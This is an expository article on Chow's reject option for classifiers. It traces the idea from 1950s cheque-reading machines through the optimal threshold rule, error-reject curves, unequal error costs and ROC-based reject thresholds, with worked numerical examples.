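# Chow's reject option: when a classifier should decline to decide

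## What it means for a classifier to reject a case

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as by reading the digits on a cheque or marking a medical scan as healthy or diseased. A classifier with a reject option can also decline to categorize a case when the risk of error is too high. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the office-machine maker Burroughs, set out the theory in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) and returned to it at IBM in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, attribute the recent revival of interest to the spread of applications and cite medical diagnosis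 and engineering as areas where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

### Inputs, labels and probabilities

The input is whatever the classifier receives, such as the scan of one printed character. A label is one of the answers it can give, which in this example are the ten digits. The loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is, given the truth. In the simplest scheme, a right label has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.

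Suppose the scan shows a smudged character. Among all characters that would produce this scan, 70% are fours, 25% are nines and 5% are other digits. These percentages are the labels' posterior probabilities, which are their probabilities given the input. The prior probabilities are how often each digit appears on cheques in general. The largest posterior probability, here 0.70, is the top-class posterior.

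The Bayes classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, that is, the loss averaged over the possible truths and weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the smudged character, the label "4" has an expected loss of 0.30 and the label "9" has one of 0.75, so the Bayes classifier answers "4". Whenever all errors cost the same, it simply picks the most likely label. The probability that this label is wrong is the conditional error, which for an input x is

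r(x) = 1 − (top-class posterior of x).

A posterior probability depends on the scan as well as on the character. The same printed character might have a probability near 1 of being a 4 when read by a sharper scanner, but only about one half when read by a worse one.

Hendrickx and colleagues add a reject option by combining a predictor, which proposes a label, with a rejector, which decides whether to issue it. The combined model returns either the label or a special symbol meaning "rejected". It rejects a case, or abstains, when it returns that symbol. The model is also called a selective classifier, and its coverage is the share of cases on which it issues a label.

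### Where the idea came from

In 1957 banks and equipment makers wanted machines that could read numerals printed on cheques in magnetic ink. In the kind of machine Chow described, a magnet magnetises the ink, a read head turns the shape of the character into a varying voltage, and a delay line holds successive samples of that voltage so the circuits can examine them together. A simple recogniser has one channel for each character. Each channel computes a weighted sum of the samples, and the recogniser chooses the character whose channel has the highest output.

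This design never makes a mistake when the printing is perfect and the circuits are noiseless. But ink deteriorates and circuits are noisy, so two channels sometimes give nearly the same output. One fix is to reject the character whenever the second-highest output exceeds some preset fraction of the highest. This rule of thumb is sensible but not guaranteed to be the best one, and it wasn't the best for either kind of noise that Chow worked through in detail.

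Chow's alternative was to treat reading as a problem in statistical decision theory, the branch of statistics that chooses actions by their expected loss. If there are c possible characters, the machine has c + 1 possible decisions, because it can choose any of the characters or reject. The designer assigns a loss to every combination of true character and decision. A misreading has a higher loss than a rejection, and a rejection has a higher loss than a correct reading. For each signal, the optimal machine calculates the expected loss of every decision and chooses the decision with the smallest. Different errors can have different losses. In Chow's example, misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine (presumably because an asterisk looks wrong in the middle of an amount).

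This requires knowing how often each character occurs and how the noise distorts it. Chow conceded that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to get, and that the optimal machine might often cost too much to build. Chow meant the design as an ideal on which engineers could model real circuits.

By 1970 engineers were comparing recognition methods by plotting error rates against reject rates, and had used such curves to design an optical page reader. In his 1970 paper, Chow noted that the curves had little theory behind them and set out to provide some. He also restated his 1957 rule in terms of the posterior probability of the most likely class, the form most people now use.

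Later sources differ on which of the two papers introduced the idea. VisionBib's bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* lists the 1957 paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification, while *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to the 1970 paper. The texts better support the earlier date, since the 1957 paper already contains the costs, the extra decision and the proof of optimality, and the 1970 paper refers back to them. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

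### Rejection as an action with a price

In many early reading machines, a rejection meant that the machine had failed to find an answer. A 1961 report from the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, describes machines that compare a character with one stored pattern after another and signal a reject if none matches closely enough.

In Chow's sense, a classifier should reject a case when withholding a label has a lower expected loss than issuing the best available one. This comparison requires a loss assigned to withholding. How closely the case matches the best label does not decide the matter on its own. A smudged four may match the stored four quite well and still be a case to reject, because it matches the stored nine almost as well. A faint and broken seven can match nothing closely and still be one that should be labeled "7", if every other digit is a far worse candidate.

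Rejecting a case creates more work for a machine or a person. The 1961 report mentions that a reject may trigger another attempt with different scanning or matching settings, which takes machine time. Other systems relied on a person. *Reading machine system with tape output*, a US patent, describes a reader that punches its results onto paper tape and keeps running when it rejects a character. An operator has time to insert the missing character by hand before the tape is complete. Another patent, *MICR rejects analysis and management information system* (MICR is magnetic ink character recognition), equates a reject rate of 1.5% at a large cheque-processing operation with 15,000 documents a day. Staff must handle each one manually and add a corrected code so that the machine can read it again.

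Few sources put dollar figures on rejections and errors, and those figures are rough. Digital Check, which sells cheque-scanning technology, estimates on an undated page that keying in unreadable characters costs 5 to 10 cents per item, while repairing a misread that nobody caught at the teller window costs $9 to $27. Another of its pages gives 25 cents for an unreadable item and 5 to 10 cents for a misread, so at least one page has the categories wrong. The company also has a commercial reason to make bad reads look expensive. Still, with any combination of these figures, a rejection costs between 0.2% and 3% as much as an uncaught error.

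The theory uses the reject cost, d, which is the cost of rejecting one case divided by the cost of one error, assuming a correct label costs nothing. If a rejection costs 10 cents and an error costs $10, then d is 0.01.

Chow pointed out in 1970 that rejecting more cases also discards some readings that would have been correct, so a machine usually has to reject more than one case to avoid one error. This loss is in addition to the handling that rejected cases need. Rejecting the smudged character above removes a 30% chance of an error, but also a 70% chance of a correct reading that would have needed no further work.

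Rejects have a practical advantage over errors because they are visible. A machine can count its rejects as it runs, but finding its errors takes extra information, usually from human inspection. A bank can therefore know its reject rate every evening without knowing its error rate. Errors also do more harm, largely because they go unnoticed. A rejected cheque goes straight to somebody who will deal with it, whereas a misread one continues through the system with the wrong number attached.

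A classifier can reach an error rate of zero by rejecting every case, if rejections don't count against it. In 1957 Chow described a less trivial error-free machine, which labels a signal only if exactly one character could have produced it and rejects all others. This machine is useful only if the noise has limits, so that some signals are unmistakable. If noise can make any character look like any other, however rarely, the machine rejects every signal.

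A rejection also differs from a label such as "not a digit", which makes a claim about the input that can be false. A rejection makes no such claim, so it is a mistake only if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to withhold a label, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity rejection applies in regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label. The classes may overlap there, as with a smudge that could be a four or a nine, or the model may be too simple to draw the true boundary. More training data of the same sort would fix neither problem. Novelty rejection applies to inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as the output of a broken sensor or an image made to fool the classifier.

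Chow's theory deals with overlap between classes. It assumes the list of possible characters is complete, so their posterior probabilities always add up to one, even when the input is a coffee stain. If the stain resembles an eight more than any other character, the posterior for eight may be high enough that the machine reads it as an eight. Detecting the stain requires a separate test of whether the input looks like a character at all.

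### Rejecting and deferring

In the theory, a classifier rejects a case when it returns no label and incurs a known penalty d, whatever happens to the case afterwards. It defers, or hands over, when it passes the case to a particular person or model, whose fee and mistakes then count towards the total. In everyday speech, "the machine rejected it" and "the machine passed it to a clerk" can describe the same event.

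Hendrickx and colleagues mention that uncertain cases could go to human experts, but their basic set-up includes only the costs of a correct prediction, a rejection and a misprediction. It does not account for how good the expert is. Similarly, rejected cases in Chow's 1970 paper go to "exceptional handling", such as a rescan or a manual inspection, and the mathematics is the same whichever is used.

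This simplification is harmless as long as the handling works about equally well on every case. Suppose a clerk's time costs 5% as much as an error, and the clerk misreads 2% of characters regardless of how they look. The expected cost of handing over a character is then 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 times the cost of an error, so we can set d to 0.07 without modeling the clerk separately.

Unlike a rule for rejecting, a rule for deferring needs a case-by-case estimate of the other party's errors, because a clerk may be better at some cases than at others. Take two characters on different cheques, each with a conditional error of 0.30 for the machine. One is smeared. The other is clearly inked, but the printing press has pushed it into the paper, which the second patent above lists among the causes of magnetic misreading. A clerk who reads by eye has no difficulty with the dented character, so handing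 it over has an expected loss of about 0.07, as before. But the smear is as hard for the clerk as for the machine. If the clerk gets 30% of such smears wrong, handing one over has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, which is more than the 0.30 expected from letting the machine guess. The better decision is therefore different for the two characters, even though the machine's posterior probabilities are identical.

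### A running example

The table describes an imaginary classifier whose inputs fall into five equally common groups. The inputs could be cheque digits, from crisp print in group A to barely legible smudges in group E. The probabilities are the true ones, so the most likely label in group C, for instance, is right 85% of the time. All errors are equally serious.

| Group | Share of all inputs | Top-class posterior | Conditional error r(x) |
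|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | 20% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 20% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| D | 20% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| E | 20% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If the classifier labels every case, its overall error rate is the average of the last column, 19.2%. No other classifier that labels every case can do better from the same inputs, because this one always picks the most likely label. Most of the errors come from groups D and E, and getting rid of them requires either better inputs or leaving some cases unlabelled.

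## Chow's rule and why it is optimal

Chow's rule rejects a case when its conditional error r(x) is greater than d, the loss assigned to a rejection, or equivalently when the top-class posterior is below 1 − d. The rule is optimal in two senses. It has the lowest average loss, counting both errors and rejections, and the lowest error rate of all rules that reject the same share of cases.

### The derivation

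For a single input x, the best label is the most likely one. Its expected loss is r(x), counting each error as a loss of 1, while rejecting has a loss of d. Rejecting is therefore better when r(x) > d.

The smudged character from the previous section has a conditional error of 0.30. If d is 0.2, rejecting it lowers the expected loss by 0.1 of an error. If d is 0.4, the machine should read it as a four, even though it will be wrong on three in ten such characters.

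The lowest achievable loss on one input is therefore min(r(x), d), the smaller of r(x) and d. The classifier's average loss weights the loss on each input by how often that input occurs, and the decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other. Chow's rule achieves the minimum on every input, so no rule has a lower average loss.

Chow proved this in 1957 by starting from a machine that rejects everything, with a loss of d per case. Labelling an input instead changes its expected loss by r(x) − d, so the best machine labels inputs where r(x) is below d and rejects those where it is above. Chow also considered machines that decide partly at random, such as one that rejects a certain signal half the time. The expected loss of a random mixture lies between the expected losses of the decisions in it, so randomness cannot improve on always choosing the best decision for each input.

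With d at 0.2, a classifier only needs to know whether the top-class posterior is above 0.8, not its exact value. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, whether the posterior is above 0.88 or above 0.96 doesn't change the decision.

### Costs for correct, wrong and rejected cases

In practice a correct label may also cost something, and the costs may be in dollars. Write *correct*, *wrong* and *rejected* for the costs of the three outcomes. If the most likely label has posterior probability p, issuing it has an expected cost of

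p × correct + (1 − p) × wrong = wrong − p × (wrong − correct).

Rejecting is cheaper when this exceeds *rejected*. Rearranging, the classifier should reject when

p < (wrong − rejected) / (wrong − correct).

Suppose a correct reading costs 2 cents in machine time, a rejection costs 22 cents and an error costs $1.02. The threshold is then (102 − 22) / (102 − 2) = 0.80. In the notation used so far,

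d = (rejected − correct) / (wrong − correct),

which here is 20/100 = 0.2. Adding the same amount to all three costs leaves d unchanged, and so does converting them into another currency. That is why the theory can set the cost of a correct label to 0 and the cost of an error to 1 without losing anything.

Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, derived the same rule for an experimenter who measures a quantum system to find out which of two states it was in, and who may discard an inconclusive result instead of guessing. When correct answers have zero cost, their threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of discarding to the cost of an error. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gave each of two classes its own costs for correct, wrong and rejected cases. If the costs are the same for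 both classes, Hu's two thresholds reduce to the single fraction above.

### Ties

When r(x) equals d exactly, labelling and rejecting have the same expected cost, and definitions differ on which to choose. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) rejects such cases, Combes and Ferrie label them, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* allows either decision or a random choice between them.

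When the conditional error equals d, the choice between labeling and rejecting has no effect on the average cost, but it can have a large effect on the error and reject rates. Suppose d is 0.30, the conditional error of group D in the running example. If the classifier labels group D, it gets 10.2% of all inputs wrong and rejects 20%, for a cost of 0.102 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.162. If it rejects group D, it gets 4.2% wrong and rejects 40%, for a cost of 0.042 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.162. Two engineers could therefore apply the same rule with the same d and report quite different error rates. This matters less when posteriors vary continuously, because exact ties then almost never happen.

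### When rejection never pays

With K classes, the posterior probabilities add up to one, so the largest is at least 1/K and the most likely label has a conditional error of at most 1 − 1/K. Once d reaches that value, no input has a conditional error above d, so rejecting is never better than labelling. That value is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten digits.

Random guessing gives the same limit. A classifier that picks one of K labels uniformly at random is right with probability 1/K, whatever the true label is. Its expected loss is 1 − 1/K, so there is no reason to reject if rejection carries a greater loss. Combes and Ferrie make this argument for their two quantum states. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, likewise require the threshold on the top-class posterior to be at least one half when there are two classes.

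Rejection can stop reducing expected loss well before d reaches this limit. In the running example, the highest conditional error is 0.45, so a classifier should label every input once d reaches 0.45, even if there are ten classes.

When d is 0, no rule can beat rejecting every case. Combes and Ferrie found the same result in the quantum problem. Physicists had studied a measurement that never misidentifies a state but is sometimes inconclusive. This measurement is optimal only in the limit where discarding results carries no penalty, and in that limit the experimenter could do equally well by discarding everything without measuring. The same is true of Chow's error-free machine. If rejection carries any penalty, the designer has a reason to accept some errors, provided that some inputs have a small enough conditional error.

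### The running example at a reject cost of 0.2

With d at 0.2, Chow's rule rejects groups D and E, whose conditional errors (0.30 and 0.45) are above 0.2, and labels groups A, B and C. The table compares this with rejecting fewer or more groups. The generalized risk is the share of all inputs that the classifier labels incorrectly.

| Groups rejected | Reject rate | Generalized risk | Total cost at d = 0.2 |
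|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.2% | 0.192 |
| E | 20% | 10.2% | 0.142 |
| D and E | 40% | 4.2% | 0.122 |
| C, D and E | 60% | 1.2% | 0.132 |
| B, C, D and E | 80% | 0.2% | 0.162 |
| All | 100% | 0% | 0.200 |

The total cost is the generalized risk plus 0.2 times the reject rate. For Chow's rule it is 0.042 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.122. Out of 1,000 inputs, the classifier gets 42 wrong and rejects 400, which count as much as another 80 errors.

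Never rejecting gives an average loss of 0.192 and always rejecting gives 0.200, so the two are nearly equal at this rejection penalty. Deciding case by case gives a loss more than a third lower than never rejecting. Rejecting group C as well would remove another 3 percentage points of error, but the extra rejections would add as much loss as 4 points of error.

### The lowest error rate for a given reject rate

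Some designers have no figure for d but know how many cases their staff can handle. For them, Chow offered a second criterion in 1957, which is to minimise the error rate for a given reject rate. The same rule is optimal under this criterion, and the proof works by exchanging cases.

Suppose Chow's rule rejects cases with a conditional error above some threshold t, and a rival rule rejects the same share of cases. We can assume that the rival issues the most likely label whenever it issues one, since any other label would only add errors. The two rules then differ on two sets of inputs:

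1. Inputs that Chow's rule rejects and the rival labels. Each has a conditional error of at least t.
2. Inputs that Chow's rule labels and the rival rejects. Each has a conditional error of at most t.

Because the reject rates are equal, these sets make up the same share of all inputs, say m. The rival's labels on the first set add at least t × m to its error rate, while Chow's labels on the second set add at most t × m. The rules agree on all other inputs, so the rival's error rate is at least as high as Chow's.

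In the running example, Chow's rule rejects groups D and E. Another rule might reject C and E instead. Both reject 40% of inputs, but labeling D adds 6 percentage points of error, while labeling C adds 3. The other rule's generalized risk is therefore 7.2%, compared with 4.2% for Chow's rule.

A rule that rejects fewer cases than Chow's can't have a lower error rate either. The high-error inputs that it accepts and Chow's rule rejects outnumber the low-error inputs that it rejects and Chow's rule accepts. Any rule with a lower error rate than Chow's must therefore reject more cases.

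This proof uses only the order of the inputs by conditional error and doesn't require a price for rejection, so a threshold chosen to produce a desired reject rate still gives the fewest errors possible at that rate. Since both rules label the same share of cases, Chow's rule also has the lowest selective risk, the error rate among labelled cases. In the example, this is 4.2 / 60 = 7%.

### How the error rate follows from the reject rate

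Chow showed in 1970 that if a classifier follows the optimal rule, its reject rates determine its error rate. Let R(s) be the share of inputs that the classifier rejects at threshold s, which are those with r(x) > s. Let E(t) be its generalized risk at threshold t, which Chow called the error rate.

As the threshold rises from 0 to t = 0.2, the classifier rejects an input with a conditional error of 0.15 until the threshold reaches 0.15, then labels it. It is therefore rejected over an interval of length 0.15. An input with a conditional error of 0.30 is rejected over the whole range, which has length 0.2. In general, an input x with conditional error r(x) is rejected over an interval of length min(r(x), t).

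There are two ways to calculate the average length of these stretches. The first is to add up the share of inputs rejected at each threshold, which gives the area under the reject curve from 0 to t:

∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds.

The second is to average min(r(x), t) over the inputs directly. Labelled inputs contribute r(x) each, which comes to E(t) in total. Rejected inputs contribute t each, which comes to t·R(t). The two results must be equal, so

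E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds − t·R(t).

When the threshold is the reject cost d, the sum E(d) + d·R(d) is the total cost of Chow's rule. The minimum total cost at price d is therefore

∫₀ᵈ R(s) ds.

In the running example, the reject rate is 100% for thresholds below 0.01, 80% from 0.01 to 0.05, 60% from 0.05 to 0.15 and 40% from 0.15 to 0.30. The area up to 0.2 is

0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.122,

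which matches the total cost in the table. Subtracting 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 leaves 0.042, which matches the generalized risk.

Combes and Ferrie checked the relation on a pair of quantum states that are hard to tell apart. With a penalty of 0.3 for discarding a result, the best strategy discards about 72% of results and gets about 4% wrong. The total penalty is about 0.26, which equals the area under the reject curve up to 0.3. In their problem, the experimenter chooses both the measurement and the decision, and the relation holds as long as both choices are optimal.

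The relation also shows how many more rejections it takes to avoid one more error. Lowering the threshold slightly from t rejects additional inputs that each have a conditional error of about t, so avoiding one more error takes about 1/t more rejections. That is about five at a threshold of 0.2 and a hundred at 0.01. This is consistent with how the rule weighs the two outcomes, since if a rejection is 0.01 times as bad as an error, it is worth rejecting up to a hundred inputs to avoid one error.

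The first rejections reduce error the most. In the table, rejecting the first 20% of inputs removes 9 percentage points of error. The next four steps of 20% remove 6, 3, 1 and 0.2 points.

Hellman and Raviv showed that the reject rate R(t) is at most the error rate without rejection divided by t. This bound can be very loose. At t = 0.2 in the running example, it is 0.192 / 0.2 = 96%, while the true reject rate is 40%. The bound is mainly useful when a classifier gets repeated independent observations of the same object. The error rate without rejection then shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, so the reject rate must shrink at least as fast.

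### Estimating errors without labels

Chow's relation uses only the reject rates at thresholds up to t. Counting rejections doesn't require true labels, so we can estimate an error rate from unlabelled data.

Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 unlabelled digits through the classifier in the running example, and each group appears 2,000 times. At a threshold of 0.2, the classifier labels groups A, B and C. From their conditional errors, the engineer can estimate 20, 100 and 300 errors respectively, a total of 420, or 4.2% of all digits, without looking at any true labels. Chow's integral gives the same estimate from the reject counts.

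This works only if the posteriors are correct. Suppose the classifier is overconfident about group D and reports a top-class posterior of 0.90 when the true value is 0.70. At a threshold of 0.2, it now labels group D. Its reported posteriors imply a generalized risk of 6.2%, but the true risk is 10.2%. The reject counts alone don't reveal the difference, because a batch of easier digits could have produced the same counts.

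Fukunaga and Kessell studied this problem in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972) for normally distributed classes whose parameters must be estimated from samples. They found that error estimates based on the observed reject rate were too low, and that the method's performance depended on the number of samples relative to the number of measurements per input.

They also used the relation to test whether a model of the classes is valid. A model predicts how often the classifier should reject at each threshold, and unlabelled cases are enough to check the prediction. A mismatch is stronger evidence against the model than a match is for it, since a wrong model can also predict the right reject rates.

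One of their tests gave better error estimates in simulations, where the designer specifies the distributions and can know the posteriors exactly. This makes sense because a conditional error varies less from case to case than a record of right and wrong answers. If the classifier in the running example labels everything, the right-or-wrong record has a variance of 0.155 and the conditional error has a variance of 0.027. Averaging conditional errors therefore needs about a sixth as many cases for the same precision.

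### The assumptions behind the proofs

The results above treat all errors as equally costly, and they also rely on four other assumptions.

1. The posteriors are known. Chow's rule compares d with the true conditional error, and an estimate may fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Hu explicitly assumes that all the distributions are known exactly, and concedes that this may never be true in practice. A later section covers estimated posteriors.

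2. The price is fixed. The cost of rejecting a case doesn't depend on how many other cases the classifier rejects. This fails if a clerk can check 500 characters a day and the 501st has to wait until morning. A price that varies from input to input is less of a problem, provided it is known in advance. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* writes the price as c(x) and rejects when the top-class posterior is at most 1 − c(x). The input-by-input proof still works in that case, but the area under a single reject curve no longer gives the total cost.

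3. There is a single decision per case. The classifier labels the case or rejects it, and d already includes the cost of whatever happens next. If a rejection leads to a second scan and another decision, the designer must work out the expected cost of that second stage before setting d. For an agent that acts in many steps, this cost can depend on everything the agent does later.

4. Cases do not affect one another. The decision on one case leaves the costs of the others unchanged, so the total is the sum of separate costs. The digits of a single cheque can violate this. Once the machine has rejected one digit, a clerk has to pull out the cheque anyway, and checking a second doubtful digit costs almost nothing extra. The machine should then reject the second digit at a much lower conditional error than it would if the rest of the cheque were clear. The inputs don't have to be statistically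 independent, however, because expected costs add up whether or not the inputs are related.

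## Thresholds when different mistakes cost different amounts

Chow's rule has a single threshold only if all errors carry the same loss. In medicine they usually don't, because missing a disease tends to do more harm than raising a false alarm. The general rule, already in Chow's 1957 paper, is to find the label with the lowest expected loss and reject the case if that loss exceeds the loss from rejecting.

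### Expected losses from a loss matrix

A loss matrix has a row for each true label and a column for each possible decision. If label i has posterior probability pᵢ, and answering j when the truth is i has loss L(i, j), then the expected loss of answering j is

Σᵢ pᵢ L(i, j).

The classifier computes this sum for every label and compares the smallest result with the reject cost, c_R.

Suppose a smudged digit stands in the dollars place on a cheque, and the loss is the size of the resulting mistake in dollars. If the digit is a four with probability 0.70 and a nine with probability 0.30, reading it as a four has an expected loss of 0.30 × 5 = $1.50, the lowest of any reading. If a second digit has the same probabilities but the alternative is a five, reading it as a four has an expected loss of only 0.30 × 1 = $0.30. When a rejection costs 50 cents, the machine should reject the first digit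 and read the second as a four. Both have a top-class posterior of 0.70, so the decision also depends on which other labels are likely.

The choice of performance measure can also make some mistakes count more than others. *Learning to reject meets longtail learning* studies balanced error, which is the average of each class's error rate, so an error on a rare class counts more than an error on a common one. The best rejector for this measure has a different form from Chow's rule. In the paper's experiments, Chow's rule did substantially better on common classes than on classes with 20 or fewer training examples.

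### Two thresholds for two classes

With two classes, the only errors are false negatives, which cost c_FN, and false positives, which cost c_FP. Let p be the probability that the case is positive, and let correct answers cost nothing. The expected costs are then

- p × c_FN for answering "negative",
- (1 − p) × c_FP for answering "positive",
- c_R for rejecting.

Rejecting is the cheapest option when c_R is below both of the others, which happens when

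c_R / c_FN < p < 1 − c_R / c_FP.

The classifier should answer "negative" below this interval and "positive" above it. If both errors cost 1, the thresholds are d and 1 − d, as in the previous section.

A classifier that can't reject switches from "negative" to "positive" where the two labels have equal expected costs, at p = c_FP / (c_FN + c_FP). Expected cost is highest at this cut-off, where it equals c_FN × c_FP / (c_FN + c_FP). The reject interval therefore exists only if c_R is below that value. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived the same limit but called it the harmonic mean of the two error costs, although it is half the harmonic mean.

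Suppose a false negative costs 10, a false positive costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.5. The classifier should reject when p, the probability that the case is positive, is between 0.05 and 0.50. Without a reject option, its cut-off would be 1/11, or about 0.09. Rejection can lower the expected cost as long as a rejection costs less than 10/11, or about 0.91.

At p = 0.3, the expected cost is 3.0 for answering "negative", 0.7 for answering "positive" and 0.5 for rejecting. A classifier that has to answer should choose "positive", even though the case is probably negative. Rejecting the case instead lowers the expected cost by 0.2.

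To apply these costs to the running example, we assume that half the cases in each group lean positive and half lean negative. In group D, for instance, p is 0.70 for half the cases and 0.30 for the other half. For the cases that lean positive, answering "positive" has an expected cost between 0.01 and 0.45, so the classifier should label all of them. The table shows the cases that lean negative.

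| Group | p | Cost of "negative" | Cost of "positive" | Best decision if rejecting costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | Negative |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Negative or reject (tie) |
| C | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.85 | Reject |
| D | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.70 | Reject |
| E | 0.45 | 4.50 | 0.55 | Reject |

The classifier should therefore reject cases in group C that are negative with probability 0.85, but label cases in group E that are positive with probability only 0.55. Its average cost is 0.306 per case, compared with 0.366 if it never rejects and always chooses the label with the lower expected cost. A single threshold on the top-class posterior can't improve on 0.366 here. For example, rejecting all of group C lowers the cost by 0.35 for each case that leans negative but raises it by 0.35 for each case that leans positive.

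### What a rejection costs

*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) relates the reject cost to the cost of classifying the case again with another system. That cost should account for all the consequences of rejection, including the reviewer's time, the harm done by the delay and the reviewer's own mistakes.

Some of these costs depend on the true class, since a delay does more harm to a sick patient than to a healthy one. Pietraszek (2007), in *On the use of ROC analysis for the optimization of abstaining classifiers*, therefore allows one reject cost for positive cases, here c_RP, and another for negative cases, c_RN. Rejecting then has an expected cost of p × c_RP + (1 − p) × c_RN. Comparing this with the cost of each label gives the reject interval

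c_RN / (c_FN − c_RP + c_RN) < p < (c_FP − c_RN) / (c_FP − c_RN + c_RP).

This interval exists only if each reject cost is lower than the cost of an error on the same class, and the fractions c_RP / c_FN and c_RN / c_FP add up to less than one.

Suppose errors cost 10 and 1 as before, and a review takes time worth 0.2. The reviewer misses 10% of sick patients, which adds 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 to the cost of rejecting a sick patient, and the delay adds 0.3 more. The reviewer also raises a false alarm for 30% of healthy patients, which adds 0.3 to the cost of rejecting a healthy one. The total cost of rejecting is therefore 1.5 for a sick patient and 0.5 for a healthy one, and the reject interval shrinks from 0.05–0.50 to about 0.06–0.25. At p = 0.3, a review has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.80, while answering "positive" immediately has an expected cost of 0.7, so the classifier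 should answer "positive".

Rejecting a case can also lose the gain from a correct answer. Pietraszek showed that adding the same amount to every entry in one row of the matrix doesn't change the best decision. So we can set the cost of correct answers to zero if we add the lost gain to both the reject cost and the error cost.

In one of Tortorella's examples, which concerns diabetes, a missed case loses 50, a correctly identified case gains 50 and a rejection loses only 12.5. Compared with a correct answer, then, missing a diabetic is worse by 100 and rejecting one is worse by 62.5. For healthy patients, an error is worse by 50 and a rejection by 37.5. A rejection is therefore 0.625 times as bad as an error for diabetics and 0.75 times as bad for healthy patients. These fractions add up to more than one, so rejection is never the best choice.

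### Finding the thresholds on an ROC curve

Tortorella's method works with any score that ranks cases from least to most likely positive, even if the score isn't a probability. It finds the two thresholds on the classifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For each possible cut-off, this curve plots the true positive rate (the share of positive cases above the cut-off) against the false positive rate (the share of negative cases above it).

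The classifier answers "positive" above an upper threshold, "negative" below a lower one, and rejects cases in between. Lowering the upper threshold slightly turns some rejections into positive labels. This saves c_R for each case that is truly positive and costs an extra c_FP − c_R for each that is negative. The slope of the curve shows how many of each there are, so the best upper threshold is where the slope equals

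(c_FP − c_R) / c_R × N/P,

where N/P is the number of negative cases per positive case in the population. By the same argument, the best lower threshold is where the slope equals

c_R / (c_FN − c_R) × N/P.

With costs of 10, 1 and 0.5, these slopes are N/P and 1/19 × N/P. Cases with scores at the two thresholds then include one positive per negative and one positive per nineteen negatives, which give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05. These thresholds match those from the formula for p, as long as the score ranks cases in the same order as the true posteriors. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (Santos-Pereira and Pires, 2005) connected Tortorella's method with a generalisation of Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the two as equivalent in theory.

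A curve drawn from a finite sample is jagged, so its slope changes erratically. Tortorella replaces the curve with its convex hull, a chain of straight segments that lies on or above the curve and gets less steep from left to right. The best threshold is at the corner where the slope passes the required value.

Tortorella tested the method on medical records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. A small neural network produced the scores. Drawing the curve and testing the method each used about 77 records. Rejection raised utility in three of seven cost settings, the ones with the highest error costs. The paper's utilities are hard to compare because those with rejection don't account for how common each class is. When recalculated from the error rates on the test records, with both classes weighted by their frequency, utility rises with rejection from about 4 to 5 in the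 mildest of the three settings, from −16 to −4 in the next, and from −56 to −11 in the most severe, where the classifier rejected roughly 60% of patients.

The main argument for the ROC method is that it does not need exact posteriors. A classifier that is overconfident but ranks cases correctly has the same ROC curve as a well-calibrated one, but Chow's rule applied to its estimated probabilities would put the thresholds in the wrong places. Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, found Chow's rule inappropriate in experiments where the posterior estimates were unreliable, and Guan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the ROC rule did better on real data. The ROC method's inventor co-wrote the first of these comparisons, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

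The method needs labelled cases to draw the curve, and small samples give poor estimates of the curve's slope. The method also covers only two classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes giving each class its own reject threshold as another remedy for inexact posteriors.

### Costs that vary with the input

The costs of errors and rejections can both vary from case to case. Suppose rejecting a digit costs 10 cents, and misreading it costs 50 cents on a small cheque and $10 on a large one. The threshold on the conditional error is then 0.2 for the small cheque and 0.01 for the large one. If a digit has a conditional error of 0.05, the machine should label it on the small cheque and reject it on the large one. In the two-class formula, c_R, c_FN and c_FP become functions of the input.

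These costs are hard to know in advance for cheques, because the cost of a misreading depends on the amount, which may be what the machine has to read. The machine can still average the cost over the possible amounts.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* applies the same reasoning to a model that predicts a quantity instead of a label. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the possible values, and its expected loss is their variance, so the model should reject an input when the variance exceeds the reject cost for that input. For example, if a delivery time has a standard deviation of 3 minutes, its variance is 9 squared minutes, and a model with a reject cost of 4 squared minutes should decline to predict it. Few people have an intuition for costs in squared minutes.

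### Returning several candidate labels

In class-selective rejection, a classifier narrows the possibilities to a set of candidate labels without choosing one. Thien Ha worked out the optimal rule for this option in the 1990s. In the loss matrix, each such set is an additional decision with its own column.

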